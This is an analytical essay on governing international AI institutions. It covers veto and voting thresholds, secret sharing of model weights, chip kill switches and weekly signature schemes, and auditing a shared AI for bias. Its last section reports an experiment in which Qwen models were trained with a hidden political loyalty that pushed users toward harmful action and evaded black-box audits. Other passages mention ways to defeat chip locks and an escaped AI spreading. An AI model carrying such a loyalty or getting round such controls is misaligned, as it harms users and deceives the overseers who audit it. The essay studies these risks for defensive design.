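Very low and very high approval thresholds both work badly. If any one of the nine members can act for the council, an unjustified action passes more than half the time, even though each member is right 90% of the time. If all nine must agree, the council fails to take a justified action in 61% of cases. Raising the threshold from six approvals to nine would stop about six more of every 100,000 unjustified proposals, but it would also block about 60 more of every 100 justified ones.

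These figures assume that members make honest, independent mistakes. If a false alarm convinces all nine, perhaps because they rely on the same AI system, no threshold will stop the action. Governments also vote for reasons other than the evidence. Suppose the dangerous cluster belongs to a member that will vote against any pause, and two allies always vote with it. Under a six-of-nine rule, the pause then passes only if all six remaining members approve, which has a 53% chance (0.9^6), and under a unanimity rule it never passes.

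The default outcome when too few members vote matters as much as the voting threshold. Suppose staff may pause a cluster unless seven of the nine members object. If everybody votes, this is equivalent to requiring three approvals, because seven cannot object if three refuse to. But if the vote closes after 12 hours and only four members can be reached in time, the pause goes ahead even if all four oppose it, whereas a rule requiring six approvals would block it even if all four supported it.

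### An inspection that goes ahead unless members stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses this second kind of default for its most intrusive inspections. In a challenge inspection, one member sends international inspectors to a site in another member's territory because it suspects a violation. The procedure appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, its ninth article:

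1. A member sends its request to the executive council and to the director-general, who heads the inspectorate. The director-general checks that the request is complete and starts preparing at once.
2. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It needs three quarters of all its members, and it may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
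4. The state that made the request and the state under suspicion take no part in that decision.
5. Afterwards the council reviews the inspectors' report. It also considers whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the state that made it should bear some of the costs.

The council has 41 members, so 31 must object to stop an inspection. If both states in the dispute sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not object. If the inspection instead needed the two-thirds majority the council uses for other important decisions, 28 members would have to vote in favour, and 14 could prevent it by staying away.

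According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, the convention's council can vote without first seeking consensus because it handles possible violations, which require quick decisions that one member could otherwise block. The conference of all members tries to reach consensus first and votes only if that fails, after a cooling-off period.

The inspected state can still shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose other ways to show that it has complied. An AI treaty would need stronger versions of these protections, because if an inspector copied a model's weights, no later review could undo the harm.

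The convention shows that governments will sign such a rule, but not how well the rule works, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but no member used the procedure against it.

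Governments may have feared that requesting an inspection would provoke retaliation, or that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear the suspect. UNIDIR reports that the convention's staff also treated many failures to meet administrative duties as implementation problems, because calling them non-compliance could create political animosity. An AI institution could reduce the political risk to any one government by letting its technical body request inspections too.

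### Could a suspect block its own inspection?

The MIRI draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Article X of the draft instead requires both council members to approve an inspection, and it doesn't bar a member from voting on its own case. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting no.

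The article contains another possible veto, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent most last-minute arguments, but the draft does not specify what happens if a state rejects every candidate. Once the council has approved an inspection, the suspected state must give access within 24 hours.

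A country outside the council, such as Brazil, could not vote against an inspection of its own territory, but it would be safe from one if either the United States or China blocked it.

A member could probably also cancel a pause. Article IV lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour until the body considers it safe to continue, but Article III gives each council member a veto over the body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses. Scher and colleagues confirm in their commentary that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The United States could therefore restart an American run that the technical body had paused. China's inspector could have refused to approve the run before it began, but the draft does not mention a right to withdraw approval later.

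The table shows what happens under the draft if the United States and China disagree.

| Decision | Rule | Result of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries approve in writing | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run that looks dangerous | The technical body orders it, and either member can veto the order | The run continues |
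| Tightening limits in an emergency | The director-general acts at once, and the council must approve within 30 days | The old limits return after 30 days at the latest |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | Both members approve | No inspection |
| Finding that a country broke the treaty | Both members agree | No finding and no joint penalty |
| Appointing the director-general or adopting the budget | Both members agree | No appointment or budget, and no stated fallback |

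Only the rule on starting a run is safe if the members disagree. Suppose each inspector independently approves 90% of harmless runs and 10% of dangerous ones. If both must approve, 81% of harmless runs and 1% of dangerous ones start. If one approval were enough, the figures would be 99% and 19%. But blocking a harmless run also does harm, and the two-inspector rule can be abused in a different way. A Chinese inspector could reject an American company's medical model to help a competitor, and the draft does not require the inspector to give reasons or decide by a deadline. The technical body can make medical training easier to approve, but either member can veto that change too.

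The draft partly makes up for its weak inspection rule. Large clusters must be in declared, continuously monitored facilities, so a veto on challenge inspections matters mainly for hidden sites. The United States and China may also use satellites and other intelligence without asking the council. Refusing an inspection would also be some evidence that a government is hiding something, because a government with nothing to hide would have less reason to refuse.

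But a government that could not get an inspection might attack instead. Although both members must agree before inspectors visit a suspicious building in either country, one member can decide on its own to bomb it. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment involved. This is supposed to be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it does not need the council's approval. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and if consensus applies to that review too, the attacker can block a finding against itself.

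Tsebelis describes a similar problem within countries, arguing that governments or even whole political systems become less stable where policy is very hard to change. A treaty body is not a national government, but its members would also have a reason to go around it if they could not get a decision from it.

The treaty depends on both the United States and China, which is a good reason to let either country block a new limit or stop the other from training a larger model. It is a weaker reason to let a country block an inspection of itself, since the other country would join mainly to check whether its rival was cheating.

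### What vetoes have done in practice

The UN Security Council is the best-known example of a body in which one member can stop everyone else. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. In June 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that all 14 other members supported.

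The UN Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. The rule does not cover votes on sanctions or the use of force, where a veto matters most.

Defenders of the veto point out that it keeps the Council from ordering action against a nuclear power, which could start a much larger war. It may also be why all five permanent members have stayed in the UN, though we can't test this. Still, an AI body would have the same problem with a member that had both nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI.

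The Council's record also shows that a veto's effect depends on the default. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's work ended a month later. Russia could not end the sanctions themselves this way, because they have no expiry date. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which any other permanent member can veto.

In 2015 the Council used this effect deliberately when it lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. The sanctions would return if a party to the deal reported a serious violation, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because keeping the sanctions lifted required a new resolution, which the Western members could veto. Britain, France and Germany reported a violation in August 2025, and the sanctions returned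 in September. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that powerful members may ignore a default even when it settles what a treaty requires.

States have sometimes moved a job to a body where no state has a veto. Until 2017, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for chemical weapons, identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the UN Security Council. In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the attackers. Russia voted against this but could not veto it.

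Before 1995, a trade ruling took effect only if all countries accepted it, so the losing side could block it. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule. A ruling now stands unless every member rejects it, including the country that won, so rejection is almost impossible.

But a losing country can appeal, and any member can veto the appointment of the judges who hear appeals. The appeals body had seven seats and needed three judges for each case. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. By December 2019 only one judge was left. Since then, a losing country has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there are too few judges to hear the appeal. Some members, including the European Union and China, have set up a substitute for disputes among themselves.

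One country thus regained the power to block rulings without changing the rule that governs them. The MIRI draft has the same weakness. The director-general serves a four-year term, and either the United States or China could refuse to agree on a successor or a budget. A simple fix would let the incumbent stay and last year's budget continue until the members agree. A country that liked the incumbent could then block a replacement indefinitely, so the extension should have a time limit, after which a deputy whom the members chose in advance would take over.

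### Ways to limit a veto

The table compares rules for pausing a dangerous cluster. As before, the accused member and two allies oppose every pause. Each of the other six approves a justified pause with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1. The percentages in the last two rows refer to pauses that the staff have already ordered.

| Rule | Justified pause takes effect | Unjustified pause takes effect |
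|---|---|---|
| All nine must approve | Never | Never |
| Six of nine must approve | 53% | 0.0001% |
| The accused cannot vote, and five of the other eight must approve | 89% | 0.006% |
| Four of nine must approve | 98% | 0.13% |
| Staff order the pause, and it stands unless seven of nine object | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| The same, but the accused cannot vote | 99.99% | 11% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error causes. If justified and unjustified proposals were equally common, requiring four approvals would be better than requiring six unless an unjustified pause did more than about 350 times as much harm as failing to make a justified one. A six-hour pause that exempts hospitals and power networks would almost certainly do less harm than that. Destroying a data centre might do more, so a higher threshold makes sense for that decision.

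An institution could have separate rules for stopping and starting. A few members, or the staff alone, could order a short pause, while a larger majority would have to approve a dangerous training run or a permanent penalty. But repeated pauses could become a permanent ban. Four members could keep renewing a pause to ruin a competitor, so each renewal should need new evidence or more support than the one before.

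Barring members from voting in their own case may achieve nothing by itself. If an action still needs six of nine approvals, the accused member's absence has the same effect as a no vote, so the threshold has to fall too, as in the third row of the table. When an action stands unless members object, the accused's absence does help, because there is one fewer possible objector. It can help too much, though, as in the last row, where an unjustified pause would survive 11% of the time.

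In a council of two, the rule would leave the accuser to decide alone. That could be acceptable for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a single state start one, and the MIRI draft limits harassment by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. Letting the accuser decide alone to confiscate chips would be dangerous, so someone else would have to judge the evidence. The two countries could agree in advance on a panel of engineers from states with no stake in the dispute, though such states may be hard to find if most members depend on one side's AI.

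A council could also make members justify their vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a different setting, in which research institutions refuse to let the military use their AI work. A veto would be available only for listed dangers, such as violations of international law, and a group would decide on it, with a right of appeal. The paper's numerical model assumes that a veto is fully enforceable, so it does not test whether this works. Requiring reasons also does little if nobody can reject bad ones. Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate after each Security Council veto, yet Russia and the United States have kept using their vetoes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because three quarters of its council must accept the grounds before an inspection stops.

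An expiry date works well for vetoes on decisions that can wait. If an inspector refuses to approve a medical training run, the refusal could lapse after 30 days unless the inspector names a specific danger. An expiry date is too slow in an emergency, because even a two-day veto could give an escaped AI system enough time to spread. In that case, the institution should pause the computing cluster first and hear the objection during the pause.

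Members could also override a veto by a large majority. If an override required seven of the other eight members' votes, it would succeed in 81% of justified cases, provided that all eight voted on the evidence. But two loyal allies of the vetoing member could block any override, because only six votes would be left. Whoever designs an override rule should therefore assume that a powerful member will have allies. The council in the MIRI draft has only two members, so it could not use this kind of override.

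The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that powerful states don't always refuse to join a body that limits their vetoes. The United States and China both joined it in 1997, although neither can block a challenge inspection on its territory by its own vote. A year later, however, Congress passed a law that lets the US president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Such a refusal would break the treaty, and other members could respond to it, but they still would not know what inspectors would have found.

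## Backing the rules with shared keys and switches

A government that refuses an inspection breaks the treaty, but it keeps the building and its contents. Voting rules have the same weakness. MacAskill's proposal for a joint AGI project would place half of the computing power in the United States, and Forethought warns that the US government could take full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. The other eight founders could vote against this or cut off chip supplies, but the machines would keep running under American guard in the meantime.

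Cryptography can make what happens inside a data centre depend on information that the host government lacks, though it cannot keep soldiers out. If a file opens only with keys from six governments, a government with one key cannot read it, even if it seizes the data centre. Chips can also be built to stop working unless outsiders keep giving permission. Both methods have weaknesses, mostly in the hardware rather than the mathematics.

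### Splitting a secret among three governments

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. Suppose Canada, Germany and Japan lock a file with the number 7, and want any two of them to be able to open it but no one alone. (A real key would have dozens of digits.) They draw a straight line that starts at height 7 and choose its slope at random. If the slope is 5, the line is

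y = 7 + 5x

Each country receives one point on the line:

| Country | x | Its share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 12 |
| Germany | 2 | 17 |
| Japan | 3 | 22 |

Two points determine a line. Canada and Germany see that the line rises by 5 in one step, so it must be at 7 one step before Canada's 12. Canada and Japan see a rise of 10 in two steps, which again gives a slope of 5 and a secret of 7.

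On its own, Canada knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 5, 8 with a slope of 4, or 100 with a slope of −88. But if Canada knew that the slope was between 0 and 10, it could work out that the secret was between 2 and 12. Real systems prevent this by dividing every number by a prime and keeping only the remainder. With the prime 11, the shares 12, 17 and 22 become 1, 6 and 0. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 now fits Canada's share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the secret.

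If three governments have to agree, the line becomes a curve that takes three points to determine. A six-of-nine rule uses a curve with five random coefficients, and five governments that pool their shares still learn nothing about the secret.

### The election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, found that such a rule can be too strict. According to IACR (2025), its members were electing three directors and four officers with Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each had created a private key, and counting the votes required all three keys, as heise online's *WTF* explains.

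The IACR wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or fix the outcome. Then one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The ballots still existed, but nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR annulled the election. Turner reported that for the rerun, the IACR replaced Yung, who had resigned, wrote clearer procedures for trustees and adopted a two-of-three rule.

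The new rule makes collusion easier. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of letting a cheater get it.

| Keys needed | Nobody can count the votes | Cheats can read the votes |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

With these invented figures, the change makes a lost election about 50 times less likely and a successful conspiracy about 150 times more likely. The change is still worthwhile because the risk of a successful conspiracy was very small to begin with.

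The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but an AI project that lost too many keys might have to repeat a training run costing up to $1 trillion, if MacAskill's forecast is right. Some of the project's members might welcome the permanent loss of a dangerous model, but they would not want to lose the system that monitors for engineered pandemics.

### Dividing a model among nine founders

MacAskill proposes encrypting the AGI project's model weights, "if technically feasible", and distributing parts among the nine founders so that decryption would require six of them, or two thirds. The project would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key, because each share in Shamir's secret sharing is as large as the secret, and a big model's weights can fill more than a thousand gigabytes. Several countries should then store copies of the encrypted file so that no single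 host could delete the only copy.

Keys would distribute power differently from MacAskill's weighted votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity but only one share of the key, the same as New Zealand. Together, the United States and its four Five Eyes partners would have five shares and need a sixth from one of the chip-making countries. Six of the other eight founders could open the file without the United States, even though they could never win a vote against it. The United States might demand a second layer of encryption that only an American key could remove. That would give it a veto over decryption, but losing that one key could make the model unusable.

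Because nine governments hold shares, thieves have nine places to look, and MacAskill concedes that more participants could make information security harder. But a thief would need six shares, and the founders can make stolen ones useless by drawing a new line through the same secret. In the example with three countries, they could change the slope from 5 to 2, which changes the shares to 9, 11 and 13. A thief who combined Canada's old 12 with Germany's new 11 would calculate a slope of −1 and the wrong secret, 13. This works only if the governments delete their old shares and change the line before the thief has enough shares from the same line.

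A founder could also split its own share among domestic institutions. Germany, for instance, could give parts to the chancellor, the parliament and the constitutional court, and require two of the three to agree. A conspiracy of six national leaders would then not be enough to open the file.

The draft treaty appended to MacAskill's proposal specifies how much computing power should be in the United States, but it doesn't include the divided model weights or the kill switches.

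### The problem of the running copy

A divided key protects a model's weights only while they are in storage. The founders have to decrypt the weights before the chips can run the model, and a host with access to the machines may then be able to save a copy. Refusing to supply key shares afterwards would not stop the host from using that copy.

This is a serious gap in MacAskill's plan because he fears a takeover after the project has created AGI. By then the model would probably be running unencrypted every day in American data centres. It would also have been unencrypted earlier, since training produces usable weights on the training machines before anyone encrypts them. The plan would help more against a thief who steals a stored file than against a host government.

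Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor. To read the data, the host would have to attack the processor itself, though it could do so in its own building and take as long as it liked.

The model could also be split between countries so that neither holds all of it. The first half of its layers could run in the United States and the second half in Germany. A language model writes a text one word fragment at a time, and each fragment would require a round trip across the Atlantic. If the round trip took a tenth of a second, the model could write at most ten fragments a second in any one text. That is fast enough for a conversation but would slow down long chains of automated research. The United States could also try to train a replacement for the German half, which might take much less work than training a whole new model.

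### Kill switches: alone or together

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The leaders could then stop a model that a host had seized, even if they couldn't stop the host from copying it. The effect of the switches depends heavily on whether each leader can use them alone.

If each founder can shut the project down alone, the United States would have to stop all eight other founders from doing so, which would be very difficult. But a mistake, a hacker or a blackmailed official in any of the nine countries could also stop the project. If each founder had a 1% chance of causing a wrongful shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 9% a year and 60% over a decade.

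A founder could also use its switch for extortion. Suppose a shutdown costs the project $100 million a day and a founder with 2% of the equity bears $2 million of that. It could threaten a shutdown unless it received a larger share of the profits. The others would together lose 49 times as much as it would, so they might give in before it used the switch.

If three founders had to act together, the risk of a wrongful shutdown would fall to about 0.008% a year, assuming their mistakes were independent. The United States could then keep its data centres running by winning over or intimidating six of the other eight founders. If six founders had to act, it would need to win over or intimidate only three. A rule that required all nine would be useless against a takeover, because the United States could refuse to switch off its own data centres.

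A switch that sends an "off" signal needs a working connection, so a government that seized a data centre could disable it by cutting the cable before Tokyo or Berlin reacted. Machines that need regular permission to continue would stop when the cable was cut, and a host would have to alter the hardware to keep them running.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a worldwide version of such permission in a January 2025 blog post, "d/acc: one year later". Buterin (2025) explains in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* that he would turn to it only if legal liability for the harm AI does proved too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

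Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip run only if it receives three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anybody can check. Each week's signatures would work on every chip, so nobody could authorise one chip without authorising the rest.

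Buterin has a political reason for this all-or-nothing design. He considers armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and expects governments to exempt them from any safety law. An exemption would be harder to arrange if military chips needed the same signatures as all others. He also thinks the nuisance of getting signatures every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

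The world's industrial AI can keep running only if all three bodies sign each week, so any one of them can stop it by doing nothing. This makes a pause easy to start, but also likely to happen by accident. Suppose each body fails to sign in 1% of weeks because of a technical fault, a strike or a budget dispute. The three bodies need to produce 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one being missed would be 79%. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, it would be 14%.

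A two-of-three rule would reduce the first figure to about 1.5%, and no single body could force concessions from the world by threatening to withhold its signature. But two bodies could keep the chips running while the third was warning of a disaster. The bodies could instead sign several weeks in advance, which would protect against strikes but also delay any pause.

The ten governments have only a few days to stop the escaped AI system's copies, and weekly signatures could be too slow for that. If the alarm came a day after the chips had received their signatures, the copies could run for another six days. The pause would also switch off the AI systems that the institution was using to find the copies, unless those systems ran on exempt hardware. The three bodies could not use this method to pause one suspicious cluster for six hours. That would require a separate key for each cluster,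 which would also let a council single out a rival's cluster.

Old chips, which lack the component, are another obstacle. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, all new chips contained the component and all old ones kept working, it would take a little over three years before a pause could cut computing power by 90%, and almost seven before it could cut it by 99%. Buterin himself calls the scheme a stopgap, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

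### What the chips would have to do

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, collect the mechanisms that a worldwide pause on large training runs could use. Four of them work in the hardware:

- A FLOP cap limits how much computation the hardware will perform.
- Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it has a valid licence.
- A fixed set restricts which chips can be connected to one another.
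- Model locking restricts where a trained model can run.

A cap on individual chips would achieve little by itself. One ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention is 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A single H100 chip would need about 320 years to reach it, but 10,000 working together at full speed would need 12 days. The hardware therefore has to detect or limit how many chips work on the same job, which is why fixed sets are on the list.

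These mechanisms are mostly proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues took them largely from earlier work by MIRI researchers and wrote in June 2025 that some were not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes. Buterin's trusted component is among these less mature mechanisms. Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that technical limits would fail without a register of chips and laws on who may make and buy them. A government could otherwise evade the limits without tampering by buying unregistered chips that lack the component.

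Tamper-proof hardware exists for smaller jobs. Banks and internet authorities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can erase the keys if somebody tries to open them. But these modules usually sit in guarded rooms owned by people who want them to stay secure. An AI chip under a treaty would belong to the party it is supposed to restrain, and that party could take a few chips apart in a laboratory to learn how to defeat the rest. It might not even need to open them if it could set back their clocks, because expired signatures would then keep working.

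The easiest way around the lock may be an ordinary update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Manufacturers issue these updates to repair faults. Suppose a chip needs three international signatures to run but accepts new firmware signed by its manufacturer alone. The manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, could send out an update that removes the signature requirement. Firmware updates therefore need a k-of-n rule at least as strict as the one they could remove.

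Signers would also have to know what they were signing. If engineers from several countries each turned the published source code into firmware and got an identical file, they could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly added anything. But an urgent security flaw may not leave enough time for this. A faster procedure for emergency repairs would be the natural place to hide a back door, so the institution should require just as many signatures for it, even if it shortens the review.

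### Sixteen years of shared control over the internet's root key

A system of this kind has protected part of the internet since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether an answer is genuine. The signatures all lead back to one root key, and anyone who controlled that key could sign false records that computers that check signatures would accept.

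The root key is kept in hardware security modules that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The modules are at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and cameras record every session, according to slides by Filip.

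Using the key takes at least three of a site's seven officers. IANA, the function within ICANN that looks after the root, sets out who can serve in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The officers must come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN, to PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or to Verisign, which manages the keys for daily use. At ceremonies usually held four times a year, they activate the root key and use it to sign the daily keys for the next three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Unlike Buterin's three bodies, they don't have to be available every week.

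Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them are needed to restore certain backup material, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. One missing person therefore cannot block either procedure, a protection the IACR's trustees lacked. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also covers what happens when the officers cannot attend. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officers took part remotely.

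IANA has separate plans for a lost key and a stolen one. Operators can restore a lost key from a backup, but they have to replace a stolen key and get computers all over the world to stop trusting it. Even a planned replacement is slow. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it after the manufacturer of its security modules decided to stop making them. It generated another in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN intends to revoke the old key in January 2027.

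ICANN postponed the previous key replacement in 2017, about two weeks before the planned date, because new data suggested that many systems still trusted only the old key. The data later turned out to be unreliable, and the replacement went ahead in October 2018 without serious trouble. An AI institution that had to replace the signing keys in millions of chips would need to be similarly willing to delay when the evidence was unclear. It would also need a way to replace the key in chips whose owners preferred the old one.

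The root key is good evidence that volunteers from rival organisations can share control of something important for many years, but weaker evidence about hostile governments. The three-of-seven rule protects the key against ICANN's staff and a few dishonest officers, but both sites are in the United States, and the rule could not stop the US government from seizing the modules and halting the ceremonies. BTW Media points out that seven officers relying on the same mistaken script do not provide seven independent judgements. It recommends that at least one participant have the knowledge and protection to question whether the action should happen at all.

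The root key also has two advantages over model weights. It can stay inside a sealed module while in use, because signing a short list of keys takes very little computation, whereas a large AI model has to be decrypted across many chips. And if the key is stolen, the internet's operators can agree to trust a different one, but a thief can use stolen weights whether or not anybody else trusts them.

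## Keeping the AI impartial between members

Shared keys determine who can run the institution's AI, but they do not make its advice fair. If six governments unlock a model that plays down evidence against one member, all six receive the same slanted advice. The slant could come from instructions a powerful member wrote, a loyalty somebody hid in the model, or a bias nobody intended.

### How an AI could come to favour one member

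Developers write a document called a model specification, or model spec, that describes how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow it. A member that drafted this document could favour itself through rules that are visible to everyone. For instance, the spec might require the AI to trust reports from national intelligence services more than other evidence. This rule names no country, but it helps the few members with large intelligence services.

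A gap in the text can have a similar effect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country, describes a hypothetical military AI system that must follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflicted, the system would sometimes carry out illegal orders. A treaty body would create the same problem if it told its AI to follow both the council's decisions and the law of the country that hosts the servers, without saying which comes first.

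A hidden loyalty does not appear in any published instructions. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely people to plant one, although officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries could also try. In April 2025 it thought planting one unnoticed in a prominent system would be very difficult, but it expected this to become easier as AI systems took over building new models, because fewer people would see the work. A system with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

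The detection AI can be biased against some members even if nobody intends it. For example, if it learned what normal network traffic looks like mostly from American and European data centres, it might raise more false alarms about a data centre in Nigeria simply because the traffic there differs from its training data.

Members can find slanted instructions by reading them, and unintended bias by comparing how the AI treats similar cases. A hidden loyalty is harder to find because whoever planted it wants the AI to pass such tests.

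### Testing for equal treatment

One useful way to test the AI for bias is to change only the country in a case. Staff could make two copies of each of 1,000 old incident files, one with the suspicious site in country A and one with it in country B, and ask the AI whether to inspect. Suppose its answer changes with the country in 100 pairs, and in 80 of those it recommends inspecting only the site in B. Without bias, the 100 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a billion tests.

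The AI may still recognise the real country from the language of the logs or the names of local companies. The test also does not detect bias in how the AI collected the evidence.

Members also have to agree on what equal treatment means. Suppose country A shares detailed logs and country B shares only monthly summaries. If the AI wrongly flags 1% of harmless sites in each country, it might catch 95% of violations in A but only 60% in B. To catch 95% in B, it might have to flag 10% of B's harmless sites. The council should choose between equal false alarm rates, which would leave more of B's violations undetected, and equal detection rates, which would subject B to more needless inspections. Otherwise, the engineers who set the AI's sensitivity would make that choice. The council could also require B to share more detailed logs.

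### Who approves the instructions

In MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, six of the nine founders must agree on the AI's values, so the Five Eyes countries would need one partner from outside their group. If the threshold were seven, they would need two.

A high threshold also makes bad instructions harder to correct. If the approved text caused the AI to overlook a type of attack, three reluctant members could block the repair under a seven-of-nine rule. The council could therefore use different thresholds for different changes:

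- Seven of nine to change whom the AI obeys, how it weighs evidence or what it tells each member.
- Five of nine for a technical correction, which lapses after 90 days unless seven members approve it.
- Three of nine to remove the AI from a particular case because they suspect bias, with a second AI system taking over.

No institution has tried these thresholds. Even seven members could agree to target the other two, for example by telling the AI to scrutinise them more closely. An instruction that singles out a member should therefore also need that member's consent. If a country has cheated before, the council can still order extra inspections of it by an ordinary vote, without changing the AI's instructions.

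The council should vote on the trained model and its test results together with the instructions, because the model may not follow the instructions. A supplier may also have trained the model to put the supplier's own rules above a customer's, so the council should see those rules too.

Members then need to know that the agency is still running the version they approved. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training and saving copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. An inspector can recalculate the code at any time and compare it with the saved copies. A match shows that nobody has altered the weights since the vote, but not that the model was honest when the council approved it.

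### What audits can establish

Forethought wants auditors to see the inside of the model and its training data, and ideally also the training code, its change history, and the logs. It recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code, so that no one person could plant a loyalty in the model. In an international institution, some of the auditors should come from outside the supplier's home country. Suppliers would worry about theft, so auditors could work on the supplier's premises and take away only their results. They could use the fingerprint to check that the model they examined is the one the agency uses.

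An experiment shows that auditors may learn little if they can only talk to a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

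Lamerton and Roger then tried five fixed ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, such as asking directly or writing the beginning of the model's answer. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Auditors who knew the politician but not the trigger did better, but no technique had a detection rate above 17% on any model. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones when it did not know the politician.

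Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate 100 random samples for how worrying they were. When one in eight training examples was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but one confirmed example would be enough to start an investigation. A cleverer attacker might get past this check by using training data that looks innocent.

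The experiment did not include audits that examine the weights. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which such audits recovered some hidden objectives and detected planted triggers, but nobody knows whether they would work against an attacker who had trained the model to evade them. The Qwen models were also small, so the exact detection rates may not apply to the most capable systems.

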